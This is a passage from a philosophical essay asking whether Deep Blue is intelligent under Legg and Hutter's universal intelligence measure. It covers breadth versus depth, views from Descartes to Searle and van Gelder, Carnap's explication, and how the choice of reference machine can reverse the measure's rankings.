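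More reasoning helped OpenAI's GPT-5 a great deal but didn't close the gap between familiar and random positions. At a moderate reasoning setting, its moves in familiar positions were on average 12 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) worse than the engine's choice. In random positions they were about 299 centipawns worse, roughly the value of a knight or bishop per move, even though the model wrote five times as much while working them out. Some of that difference may arise because random positions are harder to play. Difficulty is a less convincing explanation for the illegal moves, since checking whether a move is legal takes the same short procedure on any board. Pleiss and colleagues didn't compare the model with human players, so the experiment doesn't show how Kasparov would have done.

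The tests did include a specialist, Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned chess by playing against itself. It made no illegal moves in any of the 1,500 positions, which is unsurprising because it chooses from a list of legal moves. But the quality of its play held up too, with an average loss of 4 centipawns in its best set and 54 in its worst. So a machine that could only play chess coped with strange positions far better than models that can also translate, write programs and discuss philosophy. An agent can have breadth without much flexibility in a given domain, or the other way round, so a test of one is a poor guide to the other.

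The argument from changed rules can still be extended to breadth, because there is no clear point at which a variant of chess becomes a different game. We can move the bishops, then change the goal, then change the board, and arrive at something like shogi by small steps. If adjusting to the first change takes intelligence, it would be arbitrary to say that adjusting to the last takes none. This is a good reason to value adaptability to larger changes. But it is no reason to count simple environments more heavily than chess, or to credit an agent that has breadth only because someone prepared it for each game in advance.

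### Descartes's universal instrument

René Descartes made a similar point in 1637. In Part V of the *Discourse on the Method*, he proposed two tests for telling a real human being from a machine that looked and moved like one. The first was conversation, because he thought no machine could reply sensibly to whatever anyone said to it. The second was the range of things the machine could do. He thought it might match or surpass us at some tasks but would fail at others, and that these failures would show it acted from the arrangement of its parts and not from knowledge.

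Descartes argued that reason is a "universal instrument" that serves in every kind of situation, while a machine needs a specific arrangement of parts for each action. Life presents so many situations that, for practical purposes, no machine could contain enough arrangements to act in all of them as reason lets us act. He applied the same reasoning to animals. Many of them outdo us at something, but that doesn't show they have minds, since a clock made of wheels and springs also keeps time better than we can. He went on to conclude that the rational soul can't arise from matter and that God must create it separately.

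The step about particular arrangements has not lasted. In 1936 Alan Turing described a single machine that can carry out any computation if someone gives it the right program. Even π-basic, Legg and Hutter's table-keeping agent, has one simple mechanism that learns to press the left button in one environment and the right button in another. Since one physical mechanism can produce different behaviour in different situations, Descartes's route to an immaterial soul is closed. (A universal computer isn't adaptable merely because it could run other programs. Deep Blue ran on one.)

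His argument about evidence doesn't depend on the soul. Outstanding performance at one task is weak evidence of reason, because a special arrangement could account for it, as it does in the clock. The more varied the tasks done well, the more special arrangements we have to suppose, and the more likely it is that one general ability explains them all. Pleiss and colleagues argue similarly that a system that had learned the rules of chess shouldn't break them more often on an unfamiliar board. If it does, its success in ordinary positions may not have come from knowing the rules.

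People fail at many tasks too, and we don't conclude that they lack reason. Legg and Hutter suspect that humans might not score very highly on their measure compared with some learning programs, because much of the brain is set up to process information from the human senses. If reason has to be universal, perhaps nobody has it. Descartes's test is more useful if it measures reason by degree and allows time to learn. Someone who has never played shogi will lose at first and improve with practice, whereas Deep Blue would never have learned to make a legal move.

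Even in this milder form of the argument, Descartes treats range as a sign of reason, so a machine that had a separate part for every occasion would be a fake. Legg and Hutter think wide competence is itself intelligence. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up its replies in a gigantic table, and they say of such cases that if the machine really did well across a wide range of environments, they wouldn't care how it did so. Descartes's argument can support treating range as our best evidence of intelligence, but it takes a further argument to show that intelligence consists of range.

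### Versatility and power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, defined intelligence in a 2008 essay as efficient cross-domain optimisation. In his sense, an agent optimises when it steers events towards outcomes it prefers. In another essay that year, he proposed measuring how strongly an agent optimises by the fraction of all possible outcomes that it would rank at least as high as the one it achieved. If only one outcome in 1,024 is that good, the agent has exerted ten bits of optimisation, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

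Deep Blue is a powerful optimiser, but only on a chessboard, which is why the definition also says "cross-domain". Yudkowsky compared Deep Blue to bees, which build hives, and beavers, which build dams. Neither builds what the other does, but a human can watch both and then build a dam with a honeycomb structure to make it stronger.

Yudkowsky's definition includes the word "efficient" because an agent with unlimited resources could find good outcomes by trying everything. Legg and Hutter reject an efficiency condition. They say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. Deep Blue is narrow under both definitions, but only Yudkowsky's also penalizes it for having to examine vastly more positions than Kasparov did to beat him.

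Yudkowsky and Nate Soares develop the argument in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles an hour and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface of the sea, but either would die in the other's habitat. Humans have flown faster and dived deeper than both in machines they designed, though evolution never selected our ancestors for flying or deep diving, and they rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear. Yudkowsky and Soares credit this to the versatility of the human mind. If intelligence is whatever gave humans these abilities, then versatility is central to it.

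Yudkowsky and Soares use "generality" to mean adaptability, and they judge how general a system is by how much it learns, not how much it knows. In their example, two people move to a new town. Alice memorises a route to each place she needs to visit, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her usual routes, but Beth can find her way to somewhere new, avoid heavy traffic or even plan the streets of another town. They also treat generality as a matter of degree. Deep Blue couldn't play checkers, while variants of the algorithm behind the Go program AlphaGo went on to play chess and Atari games, but still couldn't fetch milk from the shop. Yudkowsky and Soares mention Legg and Hutter's formula in a note but say that no mature formal theory of generality exists yet, so someone can accept the argument from power and reject the formula.

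One objection is that no individual human has outdived a whale by versatility alone. Building a submarine takes thousands of people and knowledge accumulated over many generations, so the power may belong more to human culture than to the human mind. But other animals also live in groups and learn from one another, and none has developed comparable technology. A culture can accumulate knowledge only if each generation can learn things evolution did not prepare it for, so culture multiplies the effect of adaptability without replacing it.

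#### Is general intelligence a good bet?

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, questions whether general intelligence has been as successful as the argument from power assumes. He thinks we judge it by technology and control over nature because it happens to be good at producing them. He proposes measuring success by how long a lineage lasts, which doesn't favour clever species. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long, and cyanobacteria for at least 2.7 billion.

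Large brains don't seem to have helped animals survive mass extinctions either. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, the survivors tended to be small animals that ate a variety of foods and could shelter in burrows or water. Mammals evolved larger brains later, as they moved into the places the dinosaurs had left. Klotz cites evidence that, among living animals, birds with relatively large brains have lower death rates in the wild, but mammals with large brains face a greater risk of extinction because they breed more slowly. A trait can therefore help individuals survive while endangering their species. He adds that general intelligence appears to be the only survival strategy that creates threats to its own species' existence, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

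Some of these comparisons are unfair. The 450 million years is how long a whole group of related genera has lasted, while the 300,000 is for a single species. We also can't learn much about general intelligence from the extinction record, because nothing alive at the time had it. Klotz grants that a species advanced enough might foresee an asteroid and deflect it, but replies that nobody has tested this. He also says that 300,000 years is too short to judge, and that understanding, beauty and moral reasoning may have value whether or not they help a species last. His more cautious conclusion, that the long-term survival value of general intelligence is unproven, is easier to accept than the suggestion that it may be negative.

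Even the stronger conclusion would leave the argument from power mostly intact. Yudkowsky and Soares say that versatile minds can do an extraordinary range of things, and destroying their own species would be one of them. Horseshoe crabs can't start a nuclear war because they can't build a bomb. Klotz's case counts against inferring that general intelligence is good for its owners, and against measuring intelligence by survival. Legg and Hutter had already pointed out that if survival or the number of offspring were the test, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

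## Should a machine that beats the world chess champion count as intelligent?

AI researchers once expected that a machine would have to be intelligent to play chess well. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written some of the first AI programs, suggested that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. If they were right, a measure that puts Deep Blue near the bottom is flawed. A critic can accept the mathematics and still say the low score counts against the formula.

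### The moving standard

Decades before Deep Blue, Claude Shannon (1950) noted in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* that people generally thought skilful chess required thinking. He concluded that if a machine played well, people would have to either admit that machines might think or restrict their concept of thinking further.

Some people narrowed their concept of intelligence after Deep Blue won a game from Kasparov in February 1996. *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times report on the match carried by The Spokesman-Review, quotes Douglas Hofstadter: "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." His book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* had treated chess as a creative pursuit comparable to music or literature. He now thought that music and literature required a soul but chess didn't. In the same report, the technology forecaster Paul Saffo asked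 what the next "arbitrary measure" would be and suggested Go. The program AlphaGo has since mastered Go, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) lists it with Deep Blue as a machine that beat the best human players but can't solve problems outside its game.

One complaint is that every task stops counting as a mark of intelligence once a machine can do it, so no machine could ever qualify. Legg and Hutter describe the same pattern. They write that memory and arithmetic were once hallmarks of human intelligence but are now trivial for computers, and that even chess comes down largely to brute-force search. They expect our concept of intelligence to keep changing with technology, and they want a definition that stays the same. Their universal intelligence measure, Υ, does this in one respect, because it uses environments fixed in advance. A future machine that earned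 high rewards in most of them would score well even if its abilities no longer impressed people.

The complaint that people change the standard for intelligence once a machine meets it is weaker against breadth than against most other standards, because Descartes proposed a test of range in 1637, long before Deep Blue. There can also be good reasons for dropping a standard. Until computers became strong players, everyone who was good at chess was a person who could also hold a conversation and learn other games, so skill at chess was good evidence of much wider abilities. Deep Blue showed that a machine could have the skill without those abilities, so it made sense to stop treating chess skill as evidence of them. This doesn't show that people play chess without using intelligence, and Hofstadter himself added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker.

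### Was Deep Blue thinking?

In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, Kasparov called Deep Blue's offer of a pawn in the first game of the 1996 match "a wonderful and extremely human move". Simon went further and said the machine was thinking, because it could recognise useless lines of play and discard them. He admitted he had been wrong about how computers would catch up, since he had expected selectivity to matter more than brute force.

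Others said that Deep Blue showed no intelligence at all, because it searched millions of sequences "blindly" without understanding the position. After the 1997 rematch, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997) replied in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* that these critics assume only intelligent steps can produce intelligent behaviour. No explanation of intelligence could meet that requirement, because an explanation has to break intelligence down into smaller pieces that aren't themselves intelligent. A neuron carries out hundreds of tiny operations a second, and none of them is intelligent in isolation.

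When people told McDermott that grandmasters don't examine 200 million positions a second, he asked how they knew. They usually answered that grandmasters aren't aware of doing so, but we are unaware of almost everything that goes on in our minds. He doubted that grandmasters search as Deep Blue does. Suppose most of their skill comes from comparing the position with 10,000 others they have studied. We call it insight when the right one simply occurs to a grandmaster, but if we saw a computer check all 10,000, we would call it blind. He argued that if the results are essentially the same, we should call both intelligent or neither.

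McDermott suggested calling Deep Blue a "little bit" intelligent, because it knew a tremendous amount about a very narrow area. Chess masters could follow a log of its calculations. He thought this was why IBM refused to show Kasparov the logs during the match, since reading them would have been like bugging the hotel room where Kasparov planned his strategy.

McDermott defends Deep Blue only in part. In the same essay, he says the machine is "not actually intelligent", because it can win a game but can't recognise a chess piece or talk about how it won. He thinks the essence of intelligence is breadth, the ability to react creatively to a wide variety of situations. He therefore agrees with Legg and Hutter on the main point, but they differ on whether deep knowledge of one subject earns a little credit or almost none.

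McDermott also compares denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess to denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings. Hofstadter had used the same comparison a year earlier to argue the opposite, that a machine can play chess without deep thinking, just as one can fly without flapping. McDermott likens thinking to flying, the achievement itself, while Hofstadter likens it to flapping, which is only one way to achieve it. The comparison fits both views equally well, so it doesn't show which of them is right.

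#### Searle's Chess Room

The philosopher John Searle thought the whole discussion was misguided. He told The Spokesman-Review's reporter that human intelligence requires consciousness, and that he could claim as much understanding for his pocket calculator as others claimed for Deep Blue. He supported this view with a thought experiment in The New York Review of Books in 1999. A man who doesn't know chess sits in a locked room and receives symbols that mean nothing to him. He looks up what to do in a book and passes other symbols out. The symbols stand for chess positions and moves, and the book is good enough for him to win. He still doesn't understand chess, and Searle concluded that no computer understands it merely by running a chess program.

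If Searle's argument is right, it applies to every program, including one that could do anything a person can. Searle therefore reaches a conclusion similar to Legg and Hutter's, but for a reason they reject. They say that understanding matters only to the extent that it affects performance, so a machine with a very high Υ would satisfy them even if it understood nothing in Searle's sense.

Two of Searle's other points are weaker. He called chess mathematically trivial because every position has a best move, but that move can be hard to find. Shannon estimated that a typical game could go about 10¹²⁰ ways, and that a machine checking one every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. Searle also said that Kasparov's real opponent was the team of engineers and programmers. They deserve the credit for building Deep Blue, but none of them could have beaten Kasparov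 themselves, so they did more than pass on a skill they already had.

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose book Searle was reviewing, had predicted that people would respond to a computer's victory by saying that chess wasn't important anyway. Searle saw no reason for them to say that. He compared Deep Blue to a steel robot that could carry a football and that no one could tackle. We would learn nothing about human football from such a robot. Searle never accepted winning at chess as a test of intelligence, so it would be unfair to accuse him of moving the standard.

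#### Intelligence in one domain

The philosopher Tim van Gelder (1997) takes a position between these views in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, concluding that Deep Blue has a significant measure of intelligence in one formal domain and none in any other. No machine can search every line of play, so it needs rules of thumb to identify promising lines, and Deep Blue's contained a great deal of human chess knowledge. Van Gelder makes the machine sound more selective than it was, given how many positions it examined, but he is right that speed alone would not have been enough.

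Van Gelder distinguishes formal intelligence from common sense. In chess, the rules define every position and move, and nothing outside the board matters. A conversation has no such limits, so even the right answer to "How are you doing?" depends on who is asking, where, and in what tone of voice. He thinks Deep Blue has formal intelligence but lacks common sense, while most people have plenty of common sense and are bad at chess.

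Van Gelder describes both kinds as working out what to do to achieve one's goals within a certain domain. Legg and Hutter's definition is almost the same, but it requires success in a wide range of environments. Deep Blue is therefore intelligent by van Gelder's description and barely intelligent by theirs.

Some AI researchers at the time also gave Deep Blue partial credit, but wanted more autonomy before ranking it higher. They asked whether it chose its own openings, learned from past games or knew that it had played Kasparov before. Autonomy is a separate requirement from breadth, because a machine could do all of these things and still play only chess.

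### The objection from the table-keeping learner

The strongest objection to the measure concerns π-basic, the table-keeping agent that Legg and Hutter rank above Deep Blue. π-basic would be hopeless at chess, because after the first few moves it would rarely see the same position twice, so its table would be useless. Most people would surely say that Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov, is the more intelligent of the two. The critic thinks we should reject the formula for ranking them the other way, just as we would throw away a thermometer that showed ice as hotter than steam.

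Legg and Hutter can't dismiss this as intuition, because they rely on intuitions themselves. They say that π-basic is "surely more intelligent" than an agent that acts at random, and they treat the measure's sensible ordering of simple agents as evidence in its favour. By the same standard, a ranking that seems absurd is evidence against the measure.

They reply that the ranking is reasonable because they aim to measure general intelligence. An agent that can exploit basic regularities in many environments should rank above a machine that fails outside one small domain. Whether this answers the objection depends on what they mean by "general intelligence".

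Legg and Hutter might mean only one kind of intelligence among several. If so, their reply is fair, but Deep Blue's low score does not show that it lacks other kinds of intelligence, and van Gelder could accept the score without changing his mind. Or they might mean that all intelligence is general. They seem to hold this stronger view, since they present the formula as a definition of machine intelligence and write that intelligence is "much broader" than doing well at a narrow task. But the critic denies that all intelligence is general, so the reply assumes its conclusion.

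Their position as a whole isn't circular, because they have independent reasons for it, including the psychologists' definitions and Kasparov's ability to cope with new rules. But it depends entirely on those reasons, which mostly concern adaptability. They are good grounds for ranking Kasparov above Deep Blue, but they help much less with π-basic, which adapts only to the simplest patterns.

#### The trouble with depth alone

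If outstanding performance in one domain were enough for intelligence, a pocket calculator would qualify as easily as Deep Blue. As Searle pointed out, a calculator can beat any mathematician at arithmetic, yet hardly anyone would call it more intelligent than a dog.

A critic who wants chess to count as a sign of intelligence, but not arithmetic, can argue that chess is harder, though it isn't easy to say what makes it harder. Legg and Hutter suggest that a problem is difficult if its simplest good solution is complex. Arithmetic is easy by this standard because a short routine solves it. The program for a perfect chess player is also short, so chess is difficult only if the player has to move within a reasonable time. The critic therefore needs to include a time limit in the definition of difficulty.

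Even then, what counts as difficult may depend on who is solving the problem. Chen objects to defining intelligence as the ability to solve complex problems because people and machines find different things hard. He asks how such a definition would apply to a machine that does better on complex problems than on simple ones, which is rare in humans. Deep Blue is an extreme example of such a machine.

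But easy problems are poor tests too. Mice can learn their way through mazes, and some slime moulds can find the shortest path through one. Chen observes that we wouldn't think these organisms more intelligent than us even if they solved mazes faster. π-basic's successes are also on easy problems, so they are weak evidence that it is more intelligent than a chess champion.

### Depth and range in everyday judgements

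We call people "intelligent" both for depth, or how well they perform in a demanding domain, and for range, or how many different things they can handle. We call Kasparov brilliant because of his depth, since plenty of people have as much range as he does but hardly anyone can play chess like him. We also call someone bright who picks up every new job quickly without excelling at any, because that takes range. A calculator doesn't impress us because it has so little range.

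People with one great talent also have an ordinary range of human abilities. Van Gelder mentions the stereotype of the absent-minded physics professor, who is brilliant at physics and lost in everyday life. We readily call the professor intelligent, but even the most absent-minded professor can recognise colleagues, follow a conversation and learn a new card game. We take these abilities for granted because nearly everyone has them. No person can only play chess, so our judgements about one-talent people show that depth adds to the intelligence of someone who already has an ordinary human range, but not that depth would be enough without it.

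The psychologist Edwin Boring drew a similar distinction. In Chen's account, Boring held that every intelligence test measures a special ability along with a factor common to all tests. No single test can isolate the common factor, but when we add up the results of many tests, the special abilities should roughly cancel out. A chess match is a single test. When a person wins, we can reasonably credit some of the result to the common factor, but Deep Blue's result came entirely from special ability.

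This explains why the same achievement can be a sign of high general ability in Kasparov but not in Deep Blue. Special ability may still be a form of intelligence, because psychologists infer the common factor from correlations among people, and we can't use those correlations to decide whether a machine that lacks the factor is intelligent. Legg and Hutter note that many psychologists now see intelligence as a hierarchy, with a general factor at the top and more specialised abilities below. That hierarchy includes both depth and range, and some measures of machine ability score them separately.

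### Is the dispute only about a word?

McDermott, van Gelder and Legg and Hutter would probably agree about everything that Deep Blue could and couldn't do. They disagree about what to call it, which suggests that the argument might be only about a word. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap developed a way of handling such disputes when he was trying to define probability. As Chen explains, Carnap called it explication, which means replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one that is more useful to science. He thought it made little sense to ask whether the replacement was true. We should ask how satisfactory it is, by four criteria:

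- **Similarity:** we can use the new concept in most of the cases where we used the old one, though considerable differences are allowed.
- **Exactness:** clear rules determine how to use it.
- **Fruitfulness:** it helps us to state many general laws or theorems.
- **Simplicity:** it is as simple as the other three criteria allow.

Carnap's example was the word "fish", which once covered roughly everything that lived in the sea, including whales and seals. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that left out the mammals. The new concept was less similar to the old one but more useful. Legg and Hutter could similarly argue that people may once have counted any chess champion as intelligent, but that a better concept might leave Deep Blue out.

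Carnap also found that people arguing about probability were often trying to define different things. Some meant how strongly the evidence supports a claim, others meant how often something happens in the long run, and each side criticised the other's definition for failing to capture its own concept. The dispute about intelligence may be similar. If van Gelder is explicating success within a domain and Legg and Hutter are explicating success across domains, Deep Blue can be high on one and low on the other without either side being wrong.

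The choice of concept still matters because we use the word "intelligent" to decide what to expect. We expect a highly intelligent person to cope with unfamiliar problems, which Deep Blue could not do. Chen's test for fruitfulness includes the requirement that an agent that does better than another under test should also tend to do better in similar real-world situations. A chess match meets this requirement only if we want to predict chess results. That is a practical reason to keep "intelligent", without qualification, for something broader than chess.

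#### How Chen scores the definition

Chen applies Carnap's criteria to six definitions of intelligence. He groups Legg and Hutter's definition with others that define intelligence by how well an agent adapts to its environment, and he mostly judges the group as a whole.

| Criterion | Chen's judgement of the family |
|---|---|
| Similarity | Weak. It is so broad that it could include bacteria, and it neglects planning and other mental abilities. |
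| Exactness | Potentially high, if testers measure how far a learned ability extends to new settings. |
| Fruitfulness | Limited, because nobody can test an agent in every environment. |
| Simplicity | Very good. |

He prefers his own definition, which combines the ability to predict the future accurately with the ability to benefit from the predictions.

Some of these judgements fit the family better than they fit Υ. The formula rewards planning, as the playground slide example showed. Chen warns that words such as "broad" make a definition imprecise. The phrase "wide range" in the sentence Υ came from has the same fault, but the formula replaces it with a defined set of environments and a weight for each. His point about testing still applies to Υ, because Legg and Veness could only estimate scores from a sample of short programs.

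Chen objects that the definition counts too many things as intelligent, while the critic who defends Deep Blue thinks it excludes too much. Both objections can be raised against the ranking of π-basic above Deep Blue. But Chen disagrees with the critic about Deep Blue, which he uses as an example of a machine that excels at a complex problem yet lacks the breadth we expect of intelligence.

One odd ranking is compatible with Carnap's standards, since he asked for similarity to ordinary usage only in most cases. But a concept that departs from ordinary usage should make up for it by being fruitful. The narrower concept of fish, which excludes whales, is fruitful because zoologists can say more about whales by grouping them with other mammals, which also breathe air and suckle their young. So far, researchers have used Υ to prove theorems about idealised agents such as AIXI and, in one experiment,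 to put some simple learning programs in a plausible order. Unlike temperature, it doesn't yet appear in many empirical laws. Chen notes that only later science can show how fruitful a concept is. For now, Legg and Hutter can rank π-basic above Deep Blue without violating Carnap's criteria, but a critic has little reason to agree on the basis of those criteria.

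## Does the low score depend on how environments are weighted?

Anyone who accepts the formula still has to choose a reference machine, which determines the weight of every environment. Legg and Hutter don't specify one. If some reference machines put Deep Blue above π-basic, the table-keeping learner, then Deep Blue's low score depends on the choice of machine as well as on Deep Blue itself.

### The invariance theorem

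Most work on Kolmogorov complexity can ignore the choice of machine because of a result called the invariance theorem. Any universal machine can run another machine's programs if it first receives a translator. Suppose the translator that lets machine B run machine A's programs is c bits long. B can then produce any object x from the translator followed by A's shortest program for x, so

K_B(x) ≤ K_A(x) + c

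The number c depends on the two machines but not on x. A second translator gives a similar guarantee in the other direction. If both translators are 1,000 bits long, an object with a complexity of a billion bits on one machine has a complexity within 1,000 bits of that on the other, so the difference hardly matters.

The theorem also limits how much the choice of machine affects prediction. Ray Solomonoff devised a method that predicts a sequence by considering every computable explanation and giving more weight to simpler ones. Leike and Hutter explain that if a computable rule determines every digit of a binary sequence, the number of mistakes the method makes is at most a fixed multiple of the rule's complexity. Changing the machine adds only a constant to that limit.

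The theorem constrains the universal intelligence measure much less, because the measure uses K as an exponent. Adding c bits to an environment's complexity divides its weight by 2^c. A difference of 100 bits, about twelve characters of text, changes the weight by a factor of about 10³⁰. The theorem limits how far each complexity can move, but within those limits one environment can become simpler while all the others become more complex. The ranking can therefore change, whereas it would stay the same if every environment gained the same number of bits, since all the weights would shrink by the same factor.

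### A machine that reverses the ranking

We can use this freedom to put the chess specialist ahead of the plain learner in the earlier example by building a new reference machine from the old one. On the new machine, the one-bit program "1" produces chess. Every other program starts with 0, and the new machine drops the 0 and runs the rest as the old machine would. The new machine is still universal, because it can run every old program with one extra bit added. Chess now has a weight of 1/2, and every other environment has half its old weight.

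| Environment | Old weight | New weight | Value for the chess specialist | Value for the plain learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple environment A | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Simple environment B | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Simple environment C | 1/8 | 1/16 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Chess | 2^(−20) | 1/2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| **Score on the old machine** | | | **about 0.4375** | **about 0.7875** |
| **Score on the new machine** | | | **about 0.719** | **about 0.644** |

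The agents play just as they did before. The two machines also satisfy the invariance theorem, since no environment's complexity differs between them by more than 19 bits. But a 19-bit difference is enough to multiply the weight of chess by more than half a million.

The specialist outscores the learner only if chess has a large share of the total weight. The learner is 0.4 ahead in each simple environment and 0.5 behind at chess. If w is the share for chess, the two agents tie when 0.5w = 0.4(1 − w), so w is about 44%. Chess has about 53% of the weight on the new machine and about a millionth on the old one. If the learner earned nothing at chess, which is more realistic, the specialist would overtake it at about 29%.

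The same trick works for any environment. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved that for every environment there is a reference machine on which each agent's score is half its value in that environment, plus an amount as small as we like. His machine also reserves the program "1" for the favoured environment, but it puts a longer run of zeros in front of all the other programs. With eleven zeros, the other programs have a combined weight of less than a thousandth. If the favoured environment is chess, an agent's score depends almost entirely on how well it plays chess. Hibbard concluded that the measure needs a restriction on the reference machine.

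The reversal doesn't work for Deep Blue on the symmetric machines that Alexander and Hutter proposed, because Deep Blue always scores 0 on them. But its engineers could get around this with a small change, a switch that made it play to lose after it had been punished for winning. Over a long series of games, it would then do well both at chess and at a version of chess with the rewards reversed. A symmetric machine that gave those two environments most of the weight would rank it above the learner, even though it could still play only chess.

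### What Leike and Hutter proved

Leike and Hutter showed that the choice of reference machine can put almost any agent near the top of the scale and even AIXI near the bottom. They used a slightly different version of the measure, which discounts later rewards and includes a somewhat larger class of environments.

Their result about the top of the scale is that, for any agent whose choices a program can compute and any margin, however small, there is a reference machine on which the agent scores within that margin of the highest possible score. This includes Deep Blue, once we specify what it outputs in environments other than chess.

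The proof uses an environment that behaves like a mixture of all the others, in their original proportions, for as long as the agent does exactly what Deep Blue would do. The first time the agent does anything else, its rewards stop for ever. Leike and Hutter then choose a universal Turing machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight. Even the version of AIXI designed for that machine will copy Deep Blue, unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. They call these weights a dogmatic prior because the threat of hell (no reward ever again) makes AIXI conform to an arbitrary doctrine.

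This doesn't make Deep Blue better at earning rewards. Its score is the same as on the original machine, apart from a rescaling of the weights. It comes close to the top only because agents that behave differently now do worse. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent that does nothing can come close to the top in the same way.

A reference machine can also give Deep Blue a score close to 1. In another of their environments, the agent's first action determines whether it gets the maximum reward forever or no reward at all. If this environment has 99.9% of the weight, every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001. Someone who knew Deep Blue's first action could make that the rewarded one. Deep Blue would then get a nearly perfect score without playing chess, and so would any other agent with the same first action.

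AIXI has the highest score only when the measure uses the universal Turing machine for which AIXI was designed. If we keep AIXI as it is and change the measure's machine, AIXI can score as close to 0 as we like while some other agent scores close to 1. The proof chooses a machine that gives most of the weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to a state with no further reward. If we keep the measure and change AIXI's machine instead, some version of AIXI scores as close as we like to the lowest possible score.

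A poor choice of reference machine does lasting damage to AIXI's performance because an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. A predictor can recover from bad initial weights because it learns the right answer after every guess. But if AIXI's initial weights make it almost certain that a door leads to hell, AIXI will never open the door, so it can't discover that the belief is wrong.

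If rewards stop counting after a fixed number of rounds, there are even some machines on which every agent gets the same score, whether it is Deep Blue, π-basic or an agent that acts at random. Every program on such a machine starts with a string of bits that scrambles the agent's actions. The possible strings are all the same length, so they have equal weight, and any series of actions leads to the same mixture of results.

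Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely subjective", which is fair if every universal machine is an equally good choice. But their theorems show only that machines with these effects exist. They don't show that anyone would choose one by accident, and most of the machines are designed around a particular agent.

### Can we rule out the strange machines?

Legg and Hutter suggest restricting the measure to simple reference machines, for example by limiting a machine's number of internal states and symbols. They expect the choice among simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents, and they say natural choices also have little effect on how simple agents such as π-basic rank.

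A limit on complexity would exclude the machines that help Deep Blue most directly, because the chess machine has to contain the rules of chess and the dogmatic machine has to contain Deep Blue, including its evaluation function and opening library. Leike and Hutter calculated that a translator from the dogmatic machine to the original one needs roughly enough bits to describe the original machine, the favoured agent and the chosen margin. An agent that does nothing takes far fewer bits to describe than Deep Blue, so a limit that excluded Deep Blue's machine might still admit one that put the idle agent near the top.

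We need another machine to measure how simple a machine is. If we start with the old machine, the chess machine is the old machine with the rules of chess added. But someone who started with the chess machine could run the old machine's programs by adding one bit to each, and would have no reason to think the chess machine complicated. Leike and Hutter make the same objection to requiring short translators, because we would still have to choose which machine to use as the standard.

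Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a standard machine. He considered a process that moves at random from one universal machine to another, with a move more likely when the translator between them is shorter. If the share of time spent on each machine settled into a stable pattern, the most visited machines could be called the natural ones. His attempt failed because no stable pattern exists.

We can reject a reference machine that favors chess without a perfect definition of "natural". In any ordinary programming language, the rules of chess take at least hundreds of bits, so chess gets far less than the 29% or 44% of the weight it needs. A more realistic worry is that even a very simple reference machine could, by chance, give the most weight to trivial environments that reward whatever Deep Blue does by default. Using a symmetric reference machine removes this bias.

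Legg and Veness mention another safeguard: letting agents practise on sample environments before the test. A learner as powerful as AIXI would learn the peculiarities of any reference machine and score well whichever one was used. The safeguard works better for agents at the top of the ranking than for those at the bottom, which learn slowly or, like Deep Blue, not at all.

#### The AIQ test

In 2011, Legg and Veness tested some of this in practice with an estimate of universal intelligence they called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. They expected the choice of reference machine to matter, because one that resembled the programming language Lisp would favour environments that are easy to describe with lists, while one that resembled Prolog would favour environments with logical rules. A more elaborate machine might include three-dimensional space and elementary physics, so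 that the test reflected real-world problems, but it would be much harder to build.

Legg and Veness chose a very simple language called BF instead. Its eight symbols move a pointer along a tape, add or subtract one, read, write, and start or end a loop. They added a ninth symbol that writes a random value, so that environments could involve chance. They also gave each program a record of the agent's past actions. About 90% of the programs responded within the 1,000-step limit.

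The "standard learning methods" that finished between Freq and MC-AIXI were three forms of Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value of each action in each situation. The most sophisticated form, which adjusts its own learning rate, came second to MC-AIXI in the longest trials. MC-AIXI's score rose consistently when it had more time to plan, but letting it build larger models of the world seemed to stop helping after a certain point.

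Legg and Veness then varied the machine, trying 2, 10 and 20 tape symbols instead of the usual 5. They also lengthened the observations, swapped the order of the reward and the observation, discounted later rewards, and allowed the programs more computation. Some of these changes slowed the agents' learning, but the overall pattern of results stayed the same.

These were small changes to a single machine, so we can't infer from them what would happen with Lisp or Prolog. Legg and Veness acknowledged that they had only one data point, but were encouraged that it came from the first and only reference machine they tried.

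The choice of environments may also explain a result that Legg and Veness report from another group. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues compared people with a simple table-based form of Q-learning and found that the people did no better than the program. The environments had three, six or nine states with random connections between them, and the rewards and punishments followed a fixed random path from state to state. Legg and Veness suspect that such random patterns suit algorithms better than humans. If so, a poor choice of environments can make a person look no more intelligent than a simple table-based program, and it would be a mistake to read too much into Deep Blue ranking below one.

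### Do simple environments dominate the score?

Choosing a good reference machine would not answer Alexander's objection, in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, that the measure is biased towards agents that do well in simple environments. He says that almost all environments have a complexity of more than 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost completely on those with 100 bits or less.

The first part is certainly true, because there are infinitely many environments and only a finite number of programs of up to 100 bits. The second part is less clear. A single environment with a complexity of 100 bits has a weight of 2^(−100), which is less than 10^(−30), but there are many such environments, and their total weight could be much larger.

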